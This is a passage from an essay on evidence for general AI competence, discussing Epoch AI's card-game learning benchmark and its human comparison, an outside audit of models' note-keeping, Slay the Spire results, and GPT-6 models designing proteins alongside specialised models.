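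The human comparison is fairly small. Epoch AI recruited 15 players from its staff's personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. It also measured their learning differently, comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two, because people can't forget the game and start again without practice. Epoch AI thinks this method may exaggerate how much people learned, in which case the models would be even closer to them.

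The result matters more to Patel's argument than another high score in maths or programming would. In December, models could learn something unfamiliar from experience by keeping notes and using them, without any change to their weights. Epoch AI has seen more capable models write better notes, which suggests that this ability improved along with others. Developers may have trained for it, perhaps by rewarding good notes in long programming tasks. Even so, the habit also helps a model learn an obscure card game, so its use extends well beyond the tasks where developers taught it.

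But one game is limited evidence. The model has written rules that don't change, information that a score exists, and the chance to start again after a bad attempt. A new employee often has none of these. Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week, while Patel is thinking of the six months that new staff may need to become productive. We also don't know whether learning this game would help a model with another one, or with the biologist's slides.

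The test may also underestimate models, according to an outside review. In July, Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, praised the design of the game tasks but criticised how models had to store what they learned. The models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure, but agreed that models could probably learn more with a better setup.

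Progress at a second game, Slay the Spire, is weaker evidence about learning. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. They win up to 20% at the hardest setting. Each new model was better than the last, which could reflect more training on strategy games. EBR-bench, by contrast, compares the same model before and after practice.

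### General models doing specialists' work

If a general-purpose model can do work that used to require a specialised one, that seems to be evidence for general competence rather than separate skills. Scientists usually design new proteins with models built for the purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes GPT-6 models doing it by reasoning and writing code.

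Specialised models helped the GPT-6 models to supply the sequences, the chains of building blocks that make up proteins, and to choose which candidates to test, so any success should be credited to the combined system. To find out how much the GPT-6 models contributed, researchers could give the same specialised models designs from a weaker general model, or no designs at all, and see how much worse the proteins were.

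The need for specialised models suggests that one general ability wasn't enough. But the GPT-6 models had to reason about which proteins might work, write programs and use other models' results, and at least the last two skills are useful in many other jobs. That fits the shared-parts view well if OpenAI didn't teach the models this particular routine. As with Mythos Preview, the answer depends on what was in the training data.
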